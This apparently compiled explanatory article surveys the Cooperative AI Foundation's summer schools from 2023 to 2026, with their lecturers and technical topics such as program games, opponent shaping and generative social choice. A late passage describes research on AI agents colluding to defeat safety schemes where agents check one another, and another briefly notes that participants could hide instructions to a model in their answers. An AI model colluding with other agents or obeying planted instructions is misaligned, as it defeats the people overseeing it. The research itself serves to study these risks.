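# The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school lectures, 2023 to 2026

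## What is the Cooperative AI summer school, and who has lectured there?

The Cooperative AI Summer School is a short residential course on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds research on that question, has held it every year since 2023 and puts recordings of the lectures on YouTube. The foundation joined the register of charities on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, and ran its first school seven months later. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who lectured at the 2024 school, chairs its board. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would start as the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026.

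### The basic ideas

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help people, machines and organisations reach outcomes that are better for all of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's strategy (2024) defines the field as the study and development of "cooperative intelligence" in advanced AI systems. This term refers to the skills an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) needs to achieve and sustain cooperation with others. The foundation acknowledges that nobody has fully defined these skills. Kate Larson, who lectured at the 2025 school, includes communication, commitment and understanding among these skills in her University of Waterloo course slides (2025). By understanding, she means the ability to consider the consequences of actions, predict what others will do, and see what follows from their beliefs and preferences.

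The foundation treats cooperative AI as its own field because AI systems that are safe individually may still cause harm when they interact. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how agents can each choose sensibly and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Each agent therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

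An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own, and it can still be bad for every agent. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because an agent that switches to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

The game is also a simple example of a mixed-motive setting, in which agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both agents prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates. Chess is purely a conflict, since one player's win is the other's loss. Game theorists use "general-sum" for the wider class of games in which gains and losses need not cancel out, and the term appears in one of the lecture titles below.

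It's an open question how far AI agents have to share this fate. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied, which creates new difficulties and opportunities. They propose a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, aimed at cooperation. Both have lectured at the school twice.

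### Four schools, from London to Toronto

The first school met in London from 16 to 19 July 2023, according to the announcement on the mailing list of Women in Machine Learning (2023). Around 50 early-career researchers attended, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The foundation's own page for that school gives the June 2024 dates of the following year's school in Santa Cruz, which looks like a copying error. The page's advice on US visas must also come from the Santa Cruz school. The application details do fit 2023, because applicants were to hear back by 15 May 2023 and the fee covered hotel nights on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. Those nights suit a school that opened on Sunday 16 July, whereas the 2024 school opened on a Wednesday.

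The second school ran from 19 to 23 June 2024 in Santa Cruz, California, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2024* (2024) page. It had 46 attendees. The trustees noted in the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) that most of them had just started a PhD in a related topic or hoped to start one soon. Parts of a new online curriculum served as the attendees' preparatory reading.

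In 2025 the school returned to England, to Marlow, near London. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2025* (2025) page gives the dates as 9 to 13 July. The foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), a write-up by its managing director, David Norman, reports over 65 participants, the most at any of the schools so far. Attendance fell back to 45 at the fourth school, held at Victoria College in Toronto from 3 to 7 August 2026, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026).

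All four schools were in person only. Students and independent researchers paid £249 in London, $350 in Santa Cruz, £250 in Marlow and £275 in Toronto. Working professionals paid about twice as much. The price covered a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and the first dinner, and people with no institution or employer to pay for them could ask the foundation to waive it. Participants receive a digital certificate but no academic credit.

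The school's purpose has changed over these four years, according to the descriptions on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* page. In 2023 and 2024 the foundation offered students and early-career professionals in AI, computer science and related disciplines "a firm grounding in the emerging field of cooperative AI". For 2025 it made the same offer and named sociology and economics among the related disciplines. For 2026 it dropped this offer and described the school as "an advanced programme" for early-career professionals who already work in or study cooperative AI.

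Entry requirements also became more demanding. In 2023 the foundation expected a basic grounding in AI and the mathematics behind it. By 2026 applicants had to submit something they had written in the past two years, on cooperative AI or a closely related topic, before the foundation would invite them to apply in full (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Summer School 2026*, 2026). A thoughtful blog post counted as much as a published paper. The foundation advised people with nothing to submit to start with its online introductory course, which now provides much of the beginner teaching that the school used to offer.

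The timetable changed too, though less abruptly than the descriptions suggest. The London schedule has three days of speakers. Marlow already had team projects. *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025), a participant's account, describes a final hands-on challenge that followed the lectures, one-to-one meetings and two days of poster sessions. Chacon-Chamorro's group worked out how one might measure an agent's truthfulness by the relevant information it leaves out. In Toronto, projects took up the whole second half of the week. Teams wrote a proposal for a research project, a policy project or a research tool. They began with a workshop on theory of change (an account of how a piece of work is supposed to achieve its intended effect), had a session on research methods, and then did a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses in their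 ideas.

### The lecturers

The table lists everyone linked to a talk or workshop in the foundation's schedules, speaker lists, write-ups or recording titles. Titles of recorded lectures are in italics. The foundation's write-ups for 2025 and 2026 describe the talks without giving their titles, so the table gives their subjects instead.

| Year | Lecturer | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Vincent Conitzer | *Foundations of Cooperative AI* |
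| 2023 | Noam Brown | *Learning to Cooperate and Compete via Self Play* |
| 2023 | Jakob Foerster | *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games* |
| 2023 | Jesse Clifton, Michael Dennis, Yali Du, Lewis Hammond, Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Zhengyao Jiang, Akbir Khan, Joel Leibo, Caspar Oesterheld, Nisarg Shah | On the schedule; titles unknown |
| 2024 | Noam Brown | *Self-Play* |
| 2024 | Fei Fang | *Game Theory and Machine Learning for Addressing Societal Challenges* |
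| 2024 | Rachel Freedman | *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning* |
| 2024 | Gillian Hadfield | *Normative Intelligence* |
| 2024 | Edward Hughes | *Neuro-Symbolic Methods for Open-Ended Cooperative AI* |
| 2024 | Nisarg Shah | *Achieving Cooperative Outcomes in Mixed Settings* |
| 2024 | Michael Dennis, Joseph Halpern | Announced only; no known recording |
| 2025 | Audrey Tang, with Zarinah Agnew | New ways of making policy and building consensus |
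| 2025 | Ariel Procaccia | Generative social choice: AI that drafts new options for a collective decision |
| 2025 | Christian Schroeder de Witt | Security of systems made up of many AI agents |
| 2025 | Nora Ammann | Gradual disempowerment of people |
| 2025 | Vincent Conitzer | How cooperation among AI agents differs from cooperation among people |
| 2025 | Kate Larson | Coalitions of self-interested agents |
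| 2025 | Eugene Vinitsky | Agents that learn to work with people from little or no human data |
| 2025 | Michael Wellman | Evaluating agents that adapt to one another |
| 2025 | Cecilia Elena Tilli | Properties of AI agents that matter for cooperation |
| 2025 | Lewis Hammond | Doing effective research |
| 2026 | Lewis Hammond | Choosing research problems in cooperative AI; research methods |
| 2026 | Caspar Oesterheld | Which of several equilibria agents settle on |
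| 2026 | Nisarg Shah | AI that helps divided groups find common ground |
| 2026 | Noam Kolt | Law and the alignment of AI systems |
| 2026 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | A future with many different AI systems and owners |
| 2026 | Zhijing Jin | Cooperation among language-model agents |
| 2026 | Marc Lanctot | Agents that model one another and adapt |
| 2026 | Cecilia Elena Tilli | Workshop on theory of change |

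Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on fair voting and fair division, lectured in 2023, 2024 and 2026, more often than any other outside lecturer. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, also lectured at three schools, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Vincent Conitzer, who holds posts at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, lectured in 2023 and 2025. Noam Brown of OpenAI and Edward Hughes, then at Google DeepMind, both lectured at the first two schools. Caspar Oesterheld lectured in 2023 while at Carnegie Mellon and in 2026 while at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tilli took part in 2025 as a member of the foundation's staff and in 2026 from an organisation called Allelo.

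Many of these people are advisors or trustees of the foundation. All seven of its listed advisors (Brown, Conitzer, Foerster, Hughes, Jaques, Larson and Leibo) have lectured, six of them at the first school. Hadfield, Tang and Clifton are trustees. Hadfield was already on the board when she lectured, while Clifton joined it two years after the London school. The list of lecturers is therefore a good guide to whom the foundation regards as central to the field, but it would not reliably show what AI researchers in general think about cooperation.

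### What is on YouTube

The foundation says its YouTube channel has lectures from all four schools. Recordings from the last two years went up fairly quickly. Norman reported on 21 August 2025 that the Marlow talks were online, and the Toronto recordings were available by 2 September 2026, less than four weeks after the school closed. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2026) also used a short recap video of the 2025 school to advertise the next one.

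The evidence for individual lectures is patchier. Class Central, a website that catalogues online courses, has entries for some of the videos. These mostly reword the lecturer's biography, so they are adequate sources for a lecture's title and year but not for its content. Three of the entries are for London lectures, by Conitzer (*Foundations of Cooperative AI*), Brown (on self-play) and Foerster (on opponent-shaping). The other eleven people on the London schedule may well be on the channel too, but the foundation's general remark that it posted the recordings doesn't confirm this for each person.

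The speakers announced for the Santa Cruz summer school don't fully match the recordings on Class Central. An early call for applications, reddington's *Apply to the Cooperative AI Summer School!* (2024), listed five confirmed speakers: Hughes, Brown, Fang, Halpern and Shah. The foundation later added Hadfield and Dennis. Class Central has recordings of five of the seven: Brown and Fang (56 minutes each), Shah (58 minutes), and Hughes and Hadfield (no running times given). It also has a 55-minute lecture by Rachel Freedman, a PhD student at Berkeley who was on neither list.

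The remaining names on the advance speaker list are Joseph Halpern, a Cornell professor known for his work on reasoning about knowledge, and Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind. No recording of a 2024 talk by either man turns up online. They may have dropped out, or their talks may not have been recorded. Dennis was on the London schedule the year before, so he would count as a returning lecturer if he spoke in Santa Cruz.

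The lecturers at the later schools are easier to confirm, because the foundation wrote up those schools afterward. All eleven speakers announced for Marlow appear in Norman's account. In Toronto, all seven announced speakers took part, along with Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind, who was added late.

Class Central's listings for two videos on the channel, *A Foundation Model for Cooperative AI* and *Fostering Cooperation via Fairness in AI Systems*, give neither a lecturer nor a year, and no other public source seems to supply them. The videos may not come from the summer school, since the Cooperative AI Foundation also uploads its monthly online seminars to the channel. Shah may have given the fairness talk, judging by his field and his place on the 2023 schedule, but this is only a guess.

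## How can AI agents with different goals be brought to cooperate?

Agents in the prisoner's dilemma defect partly because neither can make a binding promise and partly because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Much of the technical teaching at the summer schools is about changing one of these conditions.

### Programs that read each other's code

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Vincent Conitzer's lecture in Marlow covered forms of cooperation that are possible among AI agents but not among people. One form is possible because others can see exactly how a program makes decisions, which they can't do with a person. Conitzer and Oesterheld study this in what they call a program game. Alice and Bob play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but each submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates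 or defects.

Suppose Alice and Bob submit the same program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects. She then gets 0 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects, both less than 3. The same goes for Bob, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Cooperation can be an equilibrium here because Bob's program responds to what Alice submitted, whereas in the ordinary dilemma her choice has no effect on his.

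This equilibrium is fragile because the programs must match exactly. Two programs that behave identically will still defect against each other if a single variable name differs. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Both funds would gain if both gave to climate work, but each is tempted to clean up its own town instead. Each fund's software may well contain code about its own causes, in which case the two would not match. In a December 2023 talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, Conitzer called the idea "probably very brittle".

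Sturdier programs look at what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. One type cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two such programs find these proofs and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

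Oesterheld's own proposal uses simulation. His program cooperates with 1% probability, and otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation can start another, but the 1% chance of cooperating at each level ends the chain after about a hundred levels on average. Each program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. A player who submits "always defect" against this program gets barely more than 1 on average, far below 3. The method is harder with three players because each simulated program simulates two more, so the simulations multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) addresses this problem.

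The main objection is that this approach explains what Alice and Bob should submit but not how an AI agent should reason or learn for itself, a gap Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge. Each side also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both players submitting "always defect" is still an equilibrium of the program game.

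### Improving a bargain without predicting it

Caspar Oesterheld lectured in Toronto on the equilibrium selection problem, which arises when a game has several equilibria. Agents can't work out which one to play from the definition of an equilibrium alone, and if they aim at different ones, they can end up with an outcome that nobody wanted. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, one response he described is to look for interventions that help no matter which equilibrium the agents select.

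*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed an intervention called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as it would have been, however the original game would have gone.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts. A representative can send an army to claim the desert, or yield it and use the army only for defence. If both claim it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one country claims the desert and the other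 yields, and each country prefers the one in which it claims. In the third, each representative claims with probability one quarter, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The parliaments don't know what their representatives will do.

The countries could also do without armies, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while its victim lost 5, so no sensible representative would disarm alone. The parliaments can instead agree on new instructions, under which each representative raises no army and treats a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were war, with a score of −3. In reality, such a clash is harmless and gives each country 1.

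| Representatives' choices | Original game, with armies | New game, as representatives score it | New game, as countries experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they would presumably choose the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. Neither parliament needs to predict what the representatives will choose. But each instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because otherwise one country could keep its army and invade the other. Programs that read each other's code could make such conditional commitments.

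The argument assumes that representatives avoid any action when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. People might not fear a pretend war as much as a real one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying the representatives according to the altered scores. If the representatives are software, a designer could perhaps write those scores into their objectives.

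The more serious objection is that the bargaining problem can come back, because a game may have many safe Pareto improvements that favour different parties, who must then agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) examined this problem in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, and also tried to make such improvements available in more games. Most earlier versions needed a game with spare actions that nobody would normally choose, like the unarmed options in the desert. The new versions also let players commit to paying each other or to destroying some of their own gains. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, both additions made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they allow one party to gain at another's expense.

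Their most widely applicable scheme involves selling a security to an outsider. In one version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A crash costs each of them 9, and every other outcome is worth 6 to the pair in total. The drivers agree to play a symbolic round first, and they sell a security that pays 24 if that round ends in a crash. If it does, they choose a safe outcome for the real round and settle up so that each is left with −9 and the security's holder gets the remaining 24. The drivers keep the sale price whatever happens, and anyone who thinks a symbolic crash is possible should be willing to pay something for the security. A symbolic crash still costs each driver 9, so they have no reason to play more recklessly than before.

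*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) takes another approach, renegotiation. When the players' default choices would conflict and produce an inefficient result, their programs replace that result with a better one.

With more than two parties, some may prefer a separate deal. Kate Larson's lecture in Marlow covered this problem, which belongs to cooperative game theory. A coalition is stable if no group within it would do better by leaving. Suppose any two of three agents can earn 60 together, and all three together also earn only 60. However they divide the money, some pair gets less than 60 and would gain by leaving. If the three could earn 90, an equal split would give every pair 60 and nobody would have a reason to leave. Larson also discussed fairness, meaning whether each agent's share reflects what it contributes.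 Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this theory assumes coalitions can somehow enforce their agreements. It therefore doesn't explain where that enforcement comes from.

### Learning that takes the other learner into account

Opponent shaping, the subject of Jakob Foerster's London lecture, does not require an enforceable agreement. It is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards and each agent's environment includes the others. "Opponent" just means the other agent. A naive learner changes its behaviour in whatever way would raise its own payoff if the other agent's behaviour stayed the same. Two naive learners usually learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

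Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner, LOLA for short, that takes into account how its own behaviour affects the other agent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine each agent's behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run payoffs. A naive agent 1 changes θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent expects agent 2 to take a naive step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and tries to maximise the payoff it will get after that step. It therefore changes θ₁ by

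δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in agent 2's behaviour would affect agent 1's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behaviour alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches agent 2 to act in ways that benefit agent 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can do this by answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, because agent 2 then gets a higher payoff by cooperating.

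Foerster and colleagues tested this in 50 training runs. Each agent received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. This was an early sign that self-interested learners could discover reciprocity without a programmer building it in.

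The original LOLA method has to know the other agent's parameters, or estimate them from its moves, and it assumes that the other agent learns naively. This assumption is false when both agents use LOLA. Each then expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's influence, which *COLA* (2022), a follow-up paper, calls "arrogant" behaviour.

The main objection is that an agent able to shape another's learning can use that ability to exploit that agent. Later methods have made this risk clearer. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which Foerster and three co-authors published in 2022, plans over many of the other agent's updates instead of one. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that it outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and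 colleagues (2026), including Yali Du, who was on the London schedule, trained a learning rule that, once deployed, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it observes.

The shaping agent and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the shaping agent in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the shaping agent fixed at its final behaviour from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The shaping agent had therefore drawn out the cooperation by the way it kept changing its behaviour. But when it played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

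Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, explain how agents' ability to adapt to each other can lead to both exploitation and cooperation. An agent that adapts to others is open to extortion, since a partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In their experiments, this worked when agents played half their training games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting against each other. Cooperation seems to depend on training with varied partners, which a designer can't count on outside the laboratory.

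### Self-play and its limits

The same finding is relevant to self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Noam Brown, who lectured on self-play, is known for Libratus and Pluribus, the first AI systems to beat top players at two-player and multiplayer no-limit poker, respectively, according to Class Central's entry for his London lecture.

Self-play has a strong justification in two-player zero-sum games, which are pure conflicts like chess. An equilibrium strategy there guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. Pluribus did well without this guarantee, but self-play is riskier in mixed-motive games. Copies of an agent can settle into mutual defection, or adopt a convention that a stranger doesn't share. Cars trained only with one another might all learn to keep left, and would then be dangerous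 on a road where everyone else keeps right.

Eugene Vinitsky's Marlow lecture was about agents that learn to work with unfamiliar people from little or no human data, for example in self-driving cars. Such data is expensive and scarce, and often leaves out rare but critical events. Training without it saves money, but the agent must still follow conventions that people recognise.

### Games whose moves are whole strategies

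If an agent's success depends on its company, testing it is hard too. Michael Wellman argued in Marlow that meta-game analysis can help. A meta-game treats a whole strategy, or even a whole learning method, as a single move. Researchers play the strategies against one another, enter the average payoffs in a table and analyse the table as a game. Foerster and colleagues' results for naive and LOLA learners make a small example (the row agent's payoff comes first):

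| | Naive | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with naive learning whichever method the other agent uses, so in the equilibrium of this meta-game both agents use LOLA. Ranking agents by average score can be less informative, because the ranking depends on which agents enter the tournament. For example, Lee and colleagues' agent came third in a tournament of Chicken but would have come first without one particular rival.

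A payoff table covers only the strategies that somebody thought to include. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), one of the methods Marc Lanctot presented in Toronto, deals with this by adding strategies as it goes:

1. Play a few starting strategies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table, usually by finding an equilibrium, which may mix several strategies with different probabilities.
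3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture. This is a best response.
4. Add the new strategy to the table, play the missing matches and return to step 2. Stop when the best response gains nothing.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the loop can start with only "rock" in the table. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the solution is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the table, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No strategy does better than break even against this mixture, so the loop stops.

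Lee and colleagues used a similar loop to make their learning rule harder to exploit. In each of six rounds, they trained an opponent to exploit the current rule, then trained the rule further against a mixture that included these opponents. In matching pennies, a two-player zero-sum game, this cut the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

The main objection to PSRO as a route to cooperation is that the equilibrium it finds may be a bad one. If it starts with "cooperate" in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it adds "defect", finds that mutual defection is the equilibrium and stops. If a table has several equilibria, step 2 again raises the problem of selecting one. Foerster and colleagues also note that best-response methods take the other agents' strategies as given and don't try to influence how those agents learn. Lanctot himself argued in Toronto that safe multi-agent AI will have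 to combine such advance training with reasoning during the interaction about who the other agents are and how they are changing.

### Do language-model agents cooperate?

Zhijing Jin's Toronto lecture was about what agents built on language models do in social dilemmas, and what lies behind the cases where cooperation breaks down. The factors she covered included morality, the ways agents communicate with and deceive one another, and their reasoning about mathematics and about cause and effect.

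Garcia Segura and colleagues at University College London, who are not part of Jin's group, trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play 20-round repeated games. When both agents were naive learners, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and scored 1.00 each per round. The researchers then replaced one of them with a shaping agent, which updated itself only after it had seen the other agent learn from five games in a row. The shaping agent scored 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, less than the partner would have scored from mutual defection.

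In Stag Hunt, where both agents do best when both choose the riskier option, shaping helped both. Naive pairs averaged 1.30 each, while with a shaping agent both got about 3.96. Whether shaping hurt or helped the other agent thus depended largely on the payoffs. The agents could only pick one of two moves and couldn't negotiate in words, so larger models that can talk to each other may behave differently.

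Jin's group has studied cases where cooperation is unwelcome. Some safety methods have AI agents check one another's work, and fail if the agents collude. Duclaux and colleagues, with Jin as a co-author, modelled such collusion as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between programs, not language models. They varied how much each program could learn about the other, from nothing to its full code. More transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged in a simulated population where successful programs spread. The openness that lets Conitzer's programs cooperate could also help AI agents collude against the people relying on them, so designers may sometimes want to limit what agents can learn about one another.

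## What do the lectures teach about norms, collective decisions and safety?

Bargaining and opponent shaping take each agent's goals as given. An AI system that acts for a large group first needs a way to settle its goals, because the group's members will disagree about what it should do. Social choice is the theory of turning many people's preferences into a collective decision, and several lecturers work on how AI might help with that.

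### Writing the options as well as choosing among them

Voters normally choose from a fixed list. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, they could vote to leave the European Union or to stay, but not for a compromise, even if one would have had more support. Ariel Procaccia's lecture in Marlow was about generative social choice, which uses AI to write new options. Procaccia and his colleagues introduced the idea in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz et al., 2023). Their method uses a language model to predict how highly a person would rate a statement, based on what that person has already written, and to write new statements that everyone in a group should rate highly.

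Suppose 100 people have written about abortion, and the organisers want five statements that represent the range of opinion. Each statement then has to represent 20 people.

1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is as high as possible. In other words, it looks for a statement that some group of 20 would all like.
2. That statement goes on the list and represents the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it. They leave the pool.
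3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2 with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

Any 20 people who share a view have a claim to one of the five statements. More exactly, if the model does both jobs perfectly, no 20 people would all rate some other statement at least 5 out of 6 while each rating their own statement below 5. Suppose such a group existed. When its first member left the pool, the whole group was still there, so a statement existed that 20 people would rate at least 5. The model wrote the best such statement, so the 20 people who left, including that first member, must all have rated it at least 5. This contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rated their own statement below 5. The same argument works for any other rating in place of 5. The guarantee is a little weaker than it sounds, because a group's claim is satisfied if just one member rates their own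 statement highly enough.

Fish and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They hid one of each participant's ratings and asked the model to predict it. Its average error was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The model was poor at spotting which people might agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering method for that and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

Three of the five resulting statements supported legal abortion and one opposed it. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported its being legal in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

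This is a good result, but a much simpler method came close. When the researchers just gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The matching also raised the ratings of both lists, since it gave people statements they had rated highly wherever possible. The trial is therefore better evidence that language models can portray a range of opinion than that the full procedure is necessary. The procedure's main advantage is its guarantee.

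That guarantee depends on accurate predictions. In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much it weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predictions can be wrong by up to one point, the weakened guarantee can hold even when 20 people all rate another statement 5 and their own only 3. An average error of 0.93 means some predictions were probably off by more than a point. If the model's statements win only half the support that the best possible ones would, a group needs 40 members rather than 20 to have a claim. In the worst case, no method can avoid the loss from wrong predictions.

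Boehmer and colleagues also built a version that limits the list's total length instead of the number of statements, and divides the space in proportion to group size. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority view gets nine-tenths of the text. This version did better than four alternatives on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky, but the scores came from GPT-4o, not from the people it was supposed to represent.

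Participants could also cheat, for example by hiding instructions to the model in their answers, and the model may be biased against some groups or opinions. As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues suggest a final vote in which people rate the model's statements alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the model's list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a neglected group. *Generative AI voting* (2026) looks at language models that vote for people who abstain. It is more optimistic, reporting that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies.

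### Proposals that opposed groups can accept

A list that represents everyone may contain five statements that contradict one another, which doesn't help a group that has to choose one policy. Nisarg Shah's Toronto lecture was about finding proposals that bridge opposed groups. He drew on Polis and Remesh, two online platforms where people write statements and vote on one another's. *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues including Shah and Procaccia, compares how the two platforms score a statement.

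Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they have voted, then multiplies the groups' approval rates. Remesh usually has the organisers name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and takes the lowest approval rate. Suppose there is one group of 70 people and another of 30, and two statements each win 60 approvals:

| Who approves | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|
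| 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of the 70 and all 30 of the 30 | 0.43 × 1.00 = 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis ranks the second statement higher and Remesh the first. Polis favours equal numbers of supporters from each group, while Remesh favours equal shares.

Blair and colleagues object that both platforms divide people only once. A statement might win support from both left and right but still split the young from the old. They propose using every other statement on the platform as a dividing line, checking how well the statement being scored does on both sides of each line, and averaging the results. In one version, a statement scores well if many people approve it and those people disagree with one another about much else. In tests on data from French elections and a Polis discussion, the new scores were much more robust than Polis's to missing votes.

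Bridging may also reward empty statements. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that people with opposed views agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on ones specific enough to use in a peace agreement. However, in four Polis datasets, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements bridged groups no better than clear ones, and sometimes worse. This only partly answers the worry, because a clear statement can still be too trivial to be useful.

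Shah also discussed using language models to write new proposals that reconcile people's views. Remesh now offers something similar, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). A model combines the most representative statements, experts review its draft and participants vote on the result. Shah suggested that AI agents with conflicting goals could use the same approach to find options that suit them all.

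When a model writes many candidate statements, the rule for choosing one still matters. Class Central lists fairness in voting among the subjects of Shah's 2024 lecture. Procaccia has worked on a fairness problem in the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that turns members' opinions into candidate group statements and picks one with a voting rule that favours majorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which Procaccia co-authored, illustrates the danger with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see no difference among the neutral statements and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins.

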